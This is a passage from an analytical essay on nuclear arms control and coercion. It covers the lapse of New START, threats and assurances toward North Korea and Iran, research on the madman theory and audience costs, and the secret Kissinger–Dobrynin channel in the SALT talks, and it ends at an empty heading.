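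The six months passed without progress. A source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in proposing anything further (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the lapse on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the ability to load stored warheads quickly onto existing missiles. He was speaking to a Russian state outlet and had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*,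 2026). By December, the American demand had produced nothing except the promise of dialogue at Shenzhen in November.

### What 1987 had that 2026 lacked

A threatened build-up gives a rival little reason to sign a treaty if the terms are undefined. After the United States proposed the zero option, the Soviets knew exactly which missiles they had to give up to be rid of the Pershings. China has never had such an offer. American officials have asked it to join a treaty without saying publicly how many warheads it could keep. An equal limit near 1,550 warheads would let China multiply its arsenal, while a limit near the current size of China's arsenal would require the United States and Russia to make enormous cuts. A lower limit for China alone would require it to accept permanent inferiority.

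China can also afford to answer a build-up. By most outside estimates, it spends roughly 2 percent of its output on its military, compared with the 20 to 30 percent the Soviet Union spent under Gorbachev. Threatening to outspend China is therefore much less likely to make having no deal seem worse to its leaders. Xi Jinping has no known domestic programme that depends on cutting military costs, and no Chinese leader has yet accepted the kind of inspections that made the INF Treaty possible.

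A third nuclear power complicates bargaining further. American warheads added to deter China also threaten Russia, which may then add its own. Pressure that might have worked on one rival can therefore provoke the other.

Russia is a different case because Putin had already offered to keep the limits, so the United States did not need a threat to secure them. It refused the offer because its leaders had come to value the freedom to respond to three countries more than limits on two.

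### The case for letting New START lapse

Their reasoning deserves more credit than critics such as Kimball give it. The Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress warned that the United States would soon have to deter two major nuclear powers at once, which nobody had planned for when New START was drafted. The treaty also left out Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons.

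Putin's offer also did not include inspections. American satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so Washington would have had to take the word of a government that it had accused of breaking one treaty and that had suspended another. Supporters of the lapse could also argue that a year's extension would have removed any urgency in Moscow and given Beijing no reason to change its mind.

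Supporters of such threats can also cite the 1980s. In 1984 NATO's policy seemed to have failed completely, since the missiles had arrived and the Soviets had left the talks. The treaty came eight years after the dual-track decision, on better terms than the compromise negotiators had sketched in 1982. By that standard, ten months without talks is little evidence that a threat has failed.

Supporters of Putin's offer reply that the United States would have given up almost nothing by accepting it. It could not have done much in a single year without the limits, and it could have prepared to add warheads while they held. The lapse also freed Russia to add warheads. Kimball's proposed five-power freeze would at least put the growth of China's arsenal on the agenda, but it would require China to stop while it is far behind, which China has so far refused to do.

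In 1979, NATO offered talks on the same day that it announced its missiles, and Reagan proposed specific terms two years before they arrived, which weakens the comparison with an American build-up after New START. Such a build-up might still give China a reason to bargain. To test that, Washington would have to tell Beijing which weapons it would forgo and what it wanted in return. If China responded to such an offer by building faster, the threat would have failed, as the simple example predicts for a rival that can afford to respond.

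## Threats of force and the need for assurance: North Korea and Iran

A government that threatens to bomb or impoverish a weaker state unless it abandons its nuclear programme is asking that state to give up something that might protect it from attack. The weaker state has to consider whether the threat will end once it complies. Suppose complying is worth 5 to it if the threat ends and 0 if it does not, and defying is worth 2. If *p* is the chance that the threat will end after it complies, complying is worth 5*p* on average, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 40 percent. A state that puts the chance at 30 percent will therefore defy the threat, even if it fully believes the threat will be carried out.

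Hostile rhetoric can change both sides of this comparison. Suppose the target sees a 50 percent chance that complying would end the threat. It is ready to comply, since complying is worth 2.5 and defying is worth 2. The stronger state's leader then gives a speech that makes war look more likely, which lowers the value of defiance to 1, but he also calls the target's government evil and predicts its fall. If the target's estimate drops to 15 percent, complying is worth only 0.75, and it defies. The same speech could persuade a target whose estimate fell only from 30 percent to 25. That target would have defied before the speech (1.5 against 2) but would comply after it (1.25 against 1).

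In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the actions that make a government's threat believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable. He cites studies in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers counted. He also found that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. The low success rates do not prove that the threats failed for lack of assurance, since governments often resort to threats in cases that are already difficult.

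Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. The threatening state may have other demands that carry the same penalty. An ally or a legislature may impose the penalty anyway. And a target that confesses to a secret programme may give its enemy a reason to attack. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had concluded that there was almost no chance cooperation would end the sanctions, so he stopped cooperating.

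### The "axis of evil" and the Libyan bargain

In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil", and fourteen months later the United States invaded Iraq. North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled international inspectors and in January 2003 announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The enrichment effort had begun before Bush took office, so his speech did not cause the dispute, but it made any American promise of safety harder to believe.

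The United States tried to give such a promise in September 2005. In six-country talks, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the Americans said they had no intention of attacking it. That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean deposits. American diplomats were offering relief over one issue while the Treasury imposed a penalty over another, which is the first of Pauly's three problems. North Korea soon boycotted the talks for about a year, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. It shut down its plutonium reactor in July 2007, weeks after getting the money back. The talks broke down for good in late 2008 over verification.

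Libya did make a deal, after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, negotiated in secret with Britain and the United States during 2003. American troops captured Saddam Hussein that December, when the deal was almost complete, and Pauly found that this made Gaddafi hesitate. He asked for a postponement and for assurances that the Americans would not try to overthrow him too. Prime Minister Tony Blair reassured him in a half-hour telephone call, and two days later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2006 Britain and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other.

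In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. According to the memoirs and interviews that Pauly collected, President Barack Obama and his advisers barely discussed the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene. American officials could therefore still present Libya as a model of peaceful disarmament. North Korea cited it as a reason to keep its weapons.

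### From "fire and fury" to Singapore

In July 2017 North Korea tested two missiles with enough range to threaten the American mainland. On 8 August President Trump warned that any more North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea replied within a day that it was considering missile strikes around the American island of Guam. Over the next four months it fired a missile over Japan and tested its most powerful nuclear device. Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country, and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, called him a "mentally deranged U.S. dotard". On 29 November North Korea tested a missile that could probably reach any American city, and Kim declared his nuclear force complete.

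On 1 January 2018 Kim changed his tone. He boasted of "a powerful and reliable war deterrent" but also offered to send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In March South Korean envoys visited him and then carried his invitation to Trump, who accepted at once.

The change has four competing explanations. Trump's threats came first, but they did not stop North Korea's tests that autumn. They may have worked indirectly, by frightening South Korea and China into doing more.

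Sanctions are a more plausible explanation than threats of force for Kim's turn to diplomacy. Between August and December 2017, the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports and cut its fuel imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. When Kim later offered to close nuclear facilities, he asked for relief from these sanctions in return. But most of the economic damage came after he had changed course, and in 2018 the US Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress, judged that the regime could "still trudge along" without talking to Washington.

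The end of North Korea's missile tests is the explanation that best fits the timing of Kim's overture. He made it 33 days after the last test, and in April he told his party that no more were needed.

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had been asking the North to join the Olympics since June 2017, so his mediation doesn't explain why Kim agreed in January. It does explain how the invitation led to a summit within six months. The likeliest explanation for Kim's decision is that he turned to diplomacy to seek sanctions relief once he had a deterrent to bargain with.

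### The "Libya model" remarks

A comparison with Libya nearly caused the summit to fail. In April 2018 Trump's new national security adviser, John Bolton, said he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 in mind for North Korea, meaning that it would hand over its whole programme quickly. A North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, answered that his government felt "repugnance" towards Bolton, and The Independent reported that North Korea was threatening to abandon the summit. Trump then disowned the model, but described it as the destruction of Gaddafi and said the same would probably happen if Kim did not make a deal.

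On 21 May Vice President Mike Pence told Fox News that North Korea would end like Libya if Kim refused a deal. When the interviewer said that some people saw this as a threat, Pence replied that it was "more of a fact" (Defense One 2018). *The Wrong Model* (Choquette 2018) traces how the phrase "Libya model" had turned from an example of successful disarmament into a threat of military action. It was a particularly poor threat because Gaddafi had complied, so it reminded Kim that compliance was dangerous as well as defiance.

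Another vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called Pence a "political dummy". On 24 May Trump cancelled the summit, citing North Korea's "tremendous anger and open hostility". The Arms Control Association's *'Libya Model' Upsets Summit Planning* suggests that Trump wanted to look strong rather than risk Kim cancelling first. Two days later Kim met Moon and expressed his "fixed will" to see Trump, and the summit took place in Singapore on 12 June, the original date.

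*Trump's Summit Cancellation* (2018), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, argued that the remarks were provocative but did not change North Korea's thinking, since the regime had already seen what happened to Libya. The quick recovery of the summit plans supports this. Trump's decision on 8 May to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran may have done more to undermine American assurances, because North Korean officials were preparing to negotiate with a president who had just abandoned his predecessor's deal.

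### Singapore and Hanoi

At Singapore, Trump promised security guarantees, and Kim promised to work toward the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Neither defined the phrase. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea, which he called "very provocative". That September he told a rally that he and Kim exchanged letters and "fell in love".

They met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his main nuclear complex, if the United Nations lifted the most damaging sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump would have given up most of his leverage in exchange for part of the programme. He wanted other sites included and handed Kim a paper that called for him to transfer his weapons and bomb fuel to the United States, much as Bolton had proposed. This would have required Kim to give up his deterrent before he could test any American promise.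 The talks ended early without an agreement, even though relations between the two leaders had never been warmer.

Before the Singapore summit, Charles Blair (2018) predicted in *Bolton is right* that it would almost certainly produce no substantive agreement to disarm. He cited Pentagon and CIA reports that the North Korean regime believed it needed nuclear weapons for the long term. If those reports were right, no realistic assurance would have been enough to persuade it to disarm. Still, the summits gave Kim a reason to continue his halt on long-range missile tests, which lasted until 2022.

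In August 2026 Trump said he expected to meet Kim again that year, although he had "nothing to show" for their three earlier meetings, according to CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026). The same month Park (2026) reported in *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout* that Washington had left the word "denuclearization" out of its account of a call with South Korea's foreign minister. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Korea, told Newsweek in *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (2026) that Trump may want a deal to formally end the Korean War, and that whether it would lead to disarmament was "a very open question".

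There is a case for this change of aim. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly points out that denuclearisation requires forcing North Korea to act, while deterrence requires only that it refrain from attacking, and that pressing for denuclearisation can undermine deterrence. He suggests limiting conventional forces to reassure both sides. The drawback of the new aim is that North Korea would keep its arsenal, and other governments might conclude that defiance works.

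### Does it help to seem irrational or resolute?

Some of Trump's supporters credited his unpredictability with making Kim willing to talk. Nixon had the same idea decades earlier, when he told an aide about his "madman theory", which was to make North Vietnam believe he might do anything to end the war. A threat too dangerous for a sensible leader to carry out is more believable from a leader who does not seem sensible, but other countries also can't rely on such a leader's promise to stop.

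Roseanne McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020), the most thorough test of the theory, measured how often news reports described leaders as mad and compared this with their countries' later conflicts. Its data on deterrence contain 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of countries in a given year. One country started a military dispute with the other in 0.7 percent of them. For a pair with that average risk, the estimates imply that the risk rises to about 6 percent if the potential target's leader has a strong reputation for madness. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none. A reputation for madness therefore seems to attract attacks rather than deter them.

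She also studied 759 disputes that had already begun, and counted a threat as a failure if the target responded with military threats or force. Targets did so 42 percent of the time, and her estimates imply that the rate rose to about 59 percent when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation reduced resistance, but only when the leader's country held less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. Her original article reached a different conclusion about military power because of a coding error, which she corrected. On the corrected figures, seeming slightly mad might help a North Korean leader but not an American president.

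These results have limits. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved a leader with a strong reputation for madness who had started the dispute, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. Saddam Hussein appears in twelve of the twenty observations that most influence the result on deterrence. Journalists may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already heading for war, although McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the previous year.

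In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) argues that a leader gains most from apparent madness by seeming to care to an extreme degree about one issue while remaining calculating about everything else. Other states can still expect such a leader to stop when he gets what he wants.

Sounding firm is less risky than sounding mad, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In the same data, a strong reputation for resolve had almost no effect on how often a leader became a target (coefficient 0.05, standard error 0.14). In disputes that had already begun, it was associated with more resistance, though the estimate was imprecise (coefficient 0.55, standard error 0.33). These figures concern reputations rather than particular speeches. In *Statements of Resolve* (2017), a book on American presidents' words during disputes, McManus found that firm public statements could help a president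 prevail, mainly when he had the military means and political support to act on them. In 2017 Trump had the military means, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and South Korea's president publicly opposed one.

### Iran and the 2015 agreement

The best evidence against Pauly's theory comes from Iran, and he presents it himself. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a senior American official was asked what Iran should learn from it and answered, "Take a number." The threat had no condition attached, yet Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons project that year and began negotiating with Britain, France and Germany. Fear had produced a concession without assurance, though only a partial one, since Iran hid or dispersed much of the work rather than ending it.

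Obama tried the opposite tone. In March 2009 he recorded a friendly message for the Persian new year. He also wrote twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who did not answer his request for direct talks. Iranian officials said the new American statements resembled those of the Bush administration. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad considered exchanging some enriched uranium for reactor fuel but rejected the deal after critics at home accused him of weakness.

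From 2010 the United States and its partners imposed much harsher sanctions. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014. The Pentagon made its preparations for air strikes easy to see. Jake Sullivan, an American negotiator, recalled that toward the end of 2012 Obama also began speaking more specifically about his willingness to use force.

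The two governments had started talking in private. Sullivan and a colleague met Iranian officials in Oman in the summer of 2012, a year before Iranians elected the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani as president. In Oman, one Iranian objected to the American phrase "carrots and sticks," exclaiming, "Iranians are not donkeys!" In August 2013, Washington offered to consider letting Iran enrich a little uranium under close monitoring. Obama and Rouhani spoke by telephone in September, the first direct contact between the countries' leaders since 1979. An interim agreement followed in November and the full one in July 2015. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and admit inspectors to its whole nuclear supply chain. In return, the other parties lifted the nuclear sanctions.

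The argument for pressure is strong in Iran's case, because friendly words had failed in 2009 and Rouhani campaigned on the damage sanctions had done. Pauly replies that sanctions explain why Iran wanted a deal but not why it believed the United States would honor one, since Khamenei was still telling his negotiators in 2015 not to "be fooled by their smiles". By his account, the Americans made their promise more credible through detailed terms. They separated nuclear sanctions from those over terrorism and missiles, and the agreement barred them from reimposing the same penalties under a different label. They also discouraged Israel from attacking and did not insist that Iran confess to past weapons work that their intelligence agencies already understood.

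Pauly relies heavily on interviews with American officials, many of whom wanted to defend the agreement, and has few Iranian records of the decision. He also plays down the offer on enrichment, which he thinks Iran had long taken for granted. The interim deal came only three months after that offer, so the offer probably mattered more than he allows. But his explanation accounts better than a theory based on threats alone for why Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded.

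### Withdrawal and "maximum pressure"

In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. His administration restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands covering missiles and regional policy as well as nuclear work. Bolton had recently written that American policy should be to end the Islamic Republic.

Iran made its concessions of 2013 to 2015 after its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. Exports fell to that level again in mid-2018 and to less than half a million in 2020, but this time Iran enriched more uranium, eventually to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Defiance now did more damage to Iran's economy, but Iran had less reason to think that concessions would end the sanctions. The new demands were also far larger, and Iran could hope that American voters would replace Trump.

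President Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021. Iran asked for a written guarantee that no later president would leave it. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". Iran's government had learned from Trump's withdrawal that even a sincere president could not bind his successors.

### The talks and wars of 2025 and 2026

Trump reopened talks in April 2025 and gave Iran sixty days to reach a deal. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran might keep some low-level enrichment, then said it must stop enriching altogether. On 13 June, two days before a sixth round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged sites. Iran had seen that negotiating did not protect it from bombing, whether Washington had approved Israel's attack or failed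 to prevent it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), the two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June. The memorandum set a deadline of 17 August for settling the nuclear programme and sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes* described diplomats narrowing the nuclear dispute to four issues, but the deadline passed without a settlement.

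The war cannot yet count as successful coercion over the weapons programme, because the memorandum Iran signed postponed the nuclear question. Supporters of force can point out that Iran signed less than four months after the attack, but the United States was also under pressure. The closure of the strait raised prices for American consumers, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the November elections.

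Rhetoric has since made matters worse. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) recounts how Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iran's "strength and victory". The deterrence model predicts this reaction to conciliation, though Rezaei may have been speaking mainly to Iranians. On 4 November Trump said of the bombing that he would "do it again". Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that a few days later he told CNN that diplomacy might prevent more fighting. On 12 November he posted that the United States did not need a deal, because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait!"

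Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said at a conference in Qatar on 5 December that some Iranian and U.S. demands overlapped and that talks could resume if Washington was serious, as People's Daily Online's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported. In an interview published the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States but that Washington could earn its trust by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking confidence-building steps that would let the two sides discuss them.

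The problem of inspection shows how hard such steps will be. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores uranium enriched to 60 percent, and asked for access as soon as possible. Without an inventory, Washington cannot know what Iran would be giving up. But an inventory would also show the United States and Israel where to strike, which is the danger described in Coe and Vaynman's model. Iran has little reason to take that risk while Trump says he would bomb the country again.

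## Public positions that are hard to leave, and the use of private channels

In 2025 American officials said publicly that Iran must stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iranian officials said publicly that it never would. Neither government could then accept a compromise without visibly going back on its word. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. The risk of this damage can make a leader's statements more believable, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach.

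### How a public stand binds the speaker

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, worked out the argument for crises that could end in war. Suppose a leader would lose 3 by giving way and 5 by fighting. He will give way in the end, and a rival who knows this can wait. Now suppose he threatens force on television, and voters will punish him if he backs down, so that he would lose another 4. He would now lose 7 by giving way, so he would rather fight. A rival who understands this has a reason to concede.

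A public threat is also some evidence that the speaker is willing to fight, because an unwilling leader risks more by threatening than by staying quiet. A leader who would lose 10 by fighting would back down even after making the threat, and would then lose 7 instead of the 3 he would lose by backing down without one.

In Fearon's model, audience costs grow as the confrontation goes on, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He expected democracies to have this advantage. But if both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that both could have avoided.

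When treaty talks deadlock in this way, usually nobody signs. Suppose two states are negotiating how many inspections each will allow per year. State A needs at least five and State B can accept no more than five, so they can only agree on five. Each leader would gain 2 points from a treaty at five compared with no treaty. But A's leader has told voters that he will never take fewer than eight, and B's leader has promised never to allow more than three. If each would lose 3 points at home by breaking the promise, signing at five would leave both leaders 1 point worse off than letting the talks fail.

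Leaders take this risk because a public commitment can win better terms. If B could have accepted up to eight inspections, A's promise would have left B with a choice between eight and no deal, and B would have taken eight. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu 2009) shows that this works even when each side already knows what the other wants. But both sides have the same incentive, and when both commit themselves, even fully informed governments can end up at war. The model therefore gives governments a reason to negotiate in secret.

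A leader's belligerent language can also make it harder for a rival to compromise. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) found that when a foreign leader uses such language, people see a compromise as imposed on them, which gives their own leader more reason to fight. But the public does not always object to compromise itself, since leaders are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good equally.

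The failed Paris summit of May 1960 may be an example. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarises the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev was close to pursuing détente with Eisenhower. In her view, he would have continued even after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted America's ability to spy on them, though this cannot be tested. Eisenhower had his own audience to consider, because Vice President Nixon was running for president that year and Kennedy was accusing the administration of letting American strength decline.

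### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence that the public disapproves more of leaders who make a threat and back down than of leaders who never make one. He asked more than a thousand American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to drive the invaders out but sent no troops. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Tomz also varied the invader's motives and strength and the American interests at stake. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and the penalty grew if the president had escalated further before backing down.

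Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. Leaders who made empty threats lost approval in all seven, by an average of 0.66 points on the approval scale, about half the 1.36-point loss in the original American study.

Some of this loss may come from dislike of the threat itself, since the comparison is with a leader who never made one. In a further experiment, the researchers added a leader who made the threat and carried it out. Compared with staying out, this raised approval in three countries, lowered it in two and had no clear effect in the other two. Hawkish people tended to reward the tougher leader and dovish people to punish him. Voters may also care less about consistency than Tomz thought. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about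 Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues from another experiment that voters mainly judge whether the leader seems competent. If so, a leader who can present a retreat as good judgment may lose little approval.

For audience costs to influence bargaining, the rival must also expect them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans, who read about a foreign country in a dispute with the United States over an American military base. When the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, the share of participants who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower than when he had made no threat. The drop was 27 points if the country was a democracy and 30 if it was a dictatorship, too small a difference to be meaningful. The threat also made an attack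 seem more likely, by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship. These results support Fearon's mechanism but not the special advantage he expected democracies to have.

The participants were ordinary citizens reading a short scenario, while officials have other sources of information. Katagiri and Min studied documents from the Berlin crisis and found that private Soviet statements influenced White House judgments of Soviet resolve more than public ones did. Audience cost theory would predict the opposite, since leaders risk nothing with voters when they speak privately. Katagiri and Min argue that public statements contain more noise because leaders aim them at several audiences.

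### The historical challenge

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in the crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats that committed them to anything, because they wanted to stay flexible. Eisenhower's government, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who is this vague can later say that the rival's action was not the kind he meant, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget was the response he had promised.

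Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but in those the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat. This makes it difficult to tell whether the public was angry about the unfulfilled threat or the weak policy.

The diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. He found that leaders avoided binding themselves through public commitments and that their opponents paid little attention when they did. Slantchev (2012) replied in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that these two findings are hard to reconcile. Leaders have no reason to avoid public commitments if these don't bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore the commitments if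 they do.

Slantchev also used Trachtenberg's own cases against him. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less than the public expected. In 1898 Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had to go public during a confrontation with France at Fashoda, in Sudan, to show a belligerent public that he was not giving way. After that he could not make even small concessions.

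Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the critics' doubts about the theory but think historical cases are a poor way to test it. A leader who fears punishment for an empty threat will not make one, so the punishment will rarely appear in the record even if fear of it matters.

The surveys and the histories can both be right, because voters may penalize leaders for empty threats, and leaders may avoid that penalty by choosing vague words. It remains unclear how often fear of the penalty changes what governments do.

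For arms control, the larger gap is that almost all this evidence concerns threats of military force, so it does not show how voters would treat a leader who demanded eight inspections and settled for five. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) comes closer. It argues that leaders who compromise keep more approval at home by proposing the compromise than by accepting the other side's proposal. This fits Trager's finding that people resent terms that seem imposed on them.

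### The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel

A government can use a private channel to explore a concession before its public learns that it is considering one. Norman Cousins carried private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and American and Iranian officials later used secret meetings in Oman for the same purpose. The most productive private channel in the history of arms control was between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

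The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and had stalled by the end of 1970. The Soviets wanted a separate agreement on missile defences, while the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. The Soviets also wanted to count American aircraft based within range of their territory. The White House needed progress because opposition to the Vietnam War was growing and Congress was wavering over money for missile defences, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press).

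On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered to accept an agreement on missile defences if the two sides also froze offensive missiles. He and Nixon did not tell senior American security officials about the talks. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would negotiate limits on defences and some limits on offensive weapons together. In the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's staff explained that the Soviets could now drop both the separate agreement and the demand about aircraft, because the offensive limits would be narrow and temporary.

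Each side had therefore retreated from its earlier position without having to defend every step in public. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the channel with this agreement and with others that year on access to Berlin and on holding a summit.

The channel had advantages besides secrecy. Kissinger could speak for the president, and he did not have to wait for government departments to agree. He was also improving relations with China. William Hyland, an aide, recalled that Kissinger planned from the start to combine the private talks with strong signals to Beijing (the State Department's historians quote him in *A Key Point in Our Relationship*). Washington's better relations with China gave Soviet leaders a strategic reason to want a deal, so they might have made concessions through the official delegations too, though probably more slowly.

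### The walk in the woods

In July 1982 the chief American and Soviet negotiators on medium-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. Their official positions were far apart, with Reagan publicly committed to the zero option and the Soviets rejecting any new American missiles in Europe. On the walk, the two men worked out a package that neither government had authorised. The Soviets would keep 75 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 225 warheads. The Americans would deploy 75 cruise missile launchers there, with four missiles each, or 300 warheads, but not the Pershing II.

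Both governments rejected the deal. Pentagon officials objected to giving up the faster American missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Reagan agreed with them. Moscow still would not accept new American missiles without compensation for the British and French ones. The deal thus failed mainly because officials disliked its terms, although Reagan would also have had to retreat from a prominent public proposal.

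Nitze and Kvitsinsky had as much privacy as Kissinger and Dobrynin but much less authority. They were able to talk because each could later disown any compromise they found. However, they could not commit anyone to it, and Nitze had to sell the package to officials who had not helped design it.

### What secrecy costs

Kissinger's method excluded the people who knew most about the subject. The chief American negotiator at SALT, Gerard Smith, did not know about the January offer when his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, began responding to it in their official talks in Vienna. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on a telephone call of 11 May 1971 quotes Kissinger complaining to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that Semenov was "accepting my proposition to you which Gerry Smith doesn't know about". The Office of the Historian describes Smith's later exchanges with Kissinger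 as "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

The May 1971 announcement also left open how many missile defence sites each side could have and whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines. The talks were deadlocked again until April 1972, when Kissinger made a secret trip to Moscow.

Negotiators were still arguing about submarines days before the summit. In his *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), sent to Smith on 21 May, Kissinger rejected a Soviet claim that they already had 48 modern submarines. He wanted the count to start at 41 to 43, so that the Soviets would have to retire some older submarines as they built up to the limit of 62. He called this imperative "for Congressional reasons". He also insisted that the limit of 950 Soviet submarine missiles include modern missiles on any type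 of submarine.

At the summit Nixon reopened a point that the delegations had settled in Helsinki, and the leaders and their aides began drafting treaty language themselves. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger and Gromyko argue over whether to write "significantly", "substantially" or "10–15%" in the limit on how much either side could enlarge its missile silos. The final text forbade significant increases, which the two sides defined as more than 10 to 15 percent of a silo's dimensions, but did not say whether both width and depth could grow. A silo that is 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more volume. The SALT II treaty later limited the increase in volume instead, to 32 percent.

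A study in the Reagan Library on past summits calls the 1972 meeting a "substantial achievement" marred by "considerable confusion". Some of the confusion arose because the leaders rushed to have something to sign before Nixon went home. But more experts could have checked the wording if they had known earlier what Kissinger was negotiating.

Secrecy also made critics suspicious of provisions that might have been innocent. In June 1974 Senator Henry Jackson accused Kissinger of secretly allowing the Soviets 70 more submarine missiles than Congress had been told about. The dispute concerned modern missiles on older submarines, the gap that Kissinger had wanted Smith to close. Kissinger denied making any secret concession, but he was hard to believe because he had hidden so much of the negotiation.

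### Negotiating under social media

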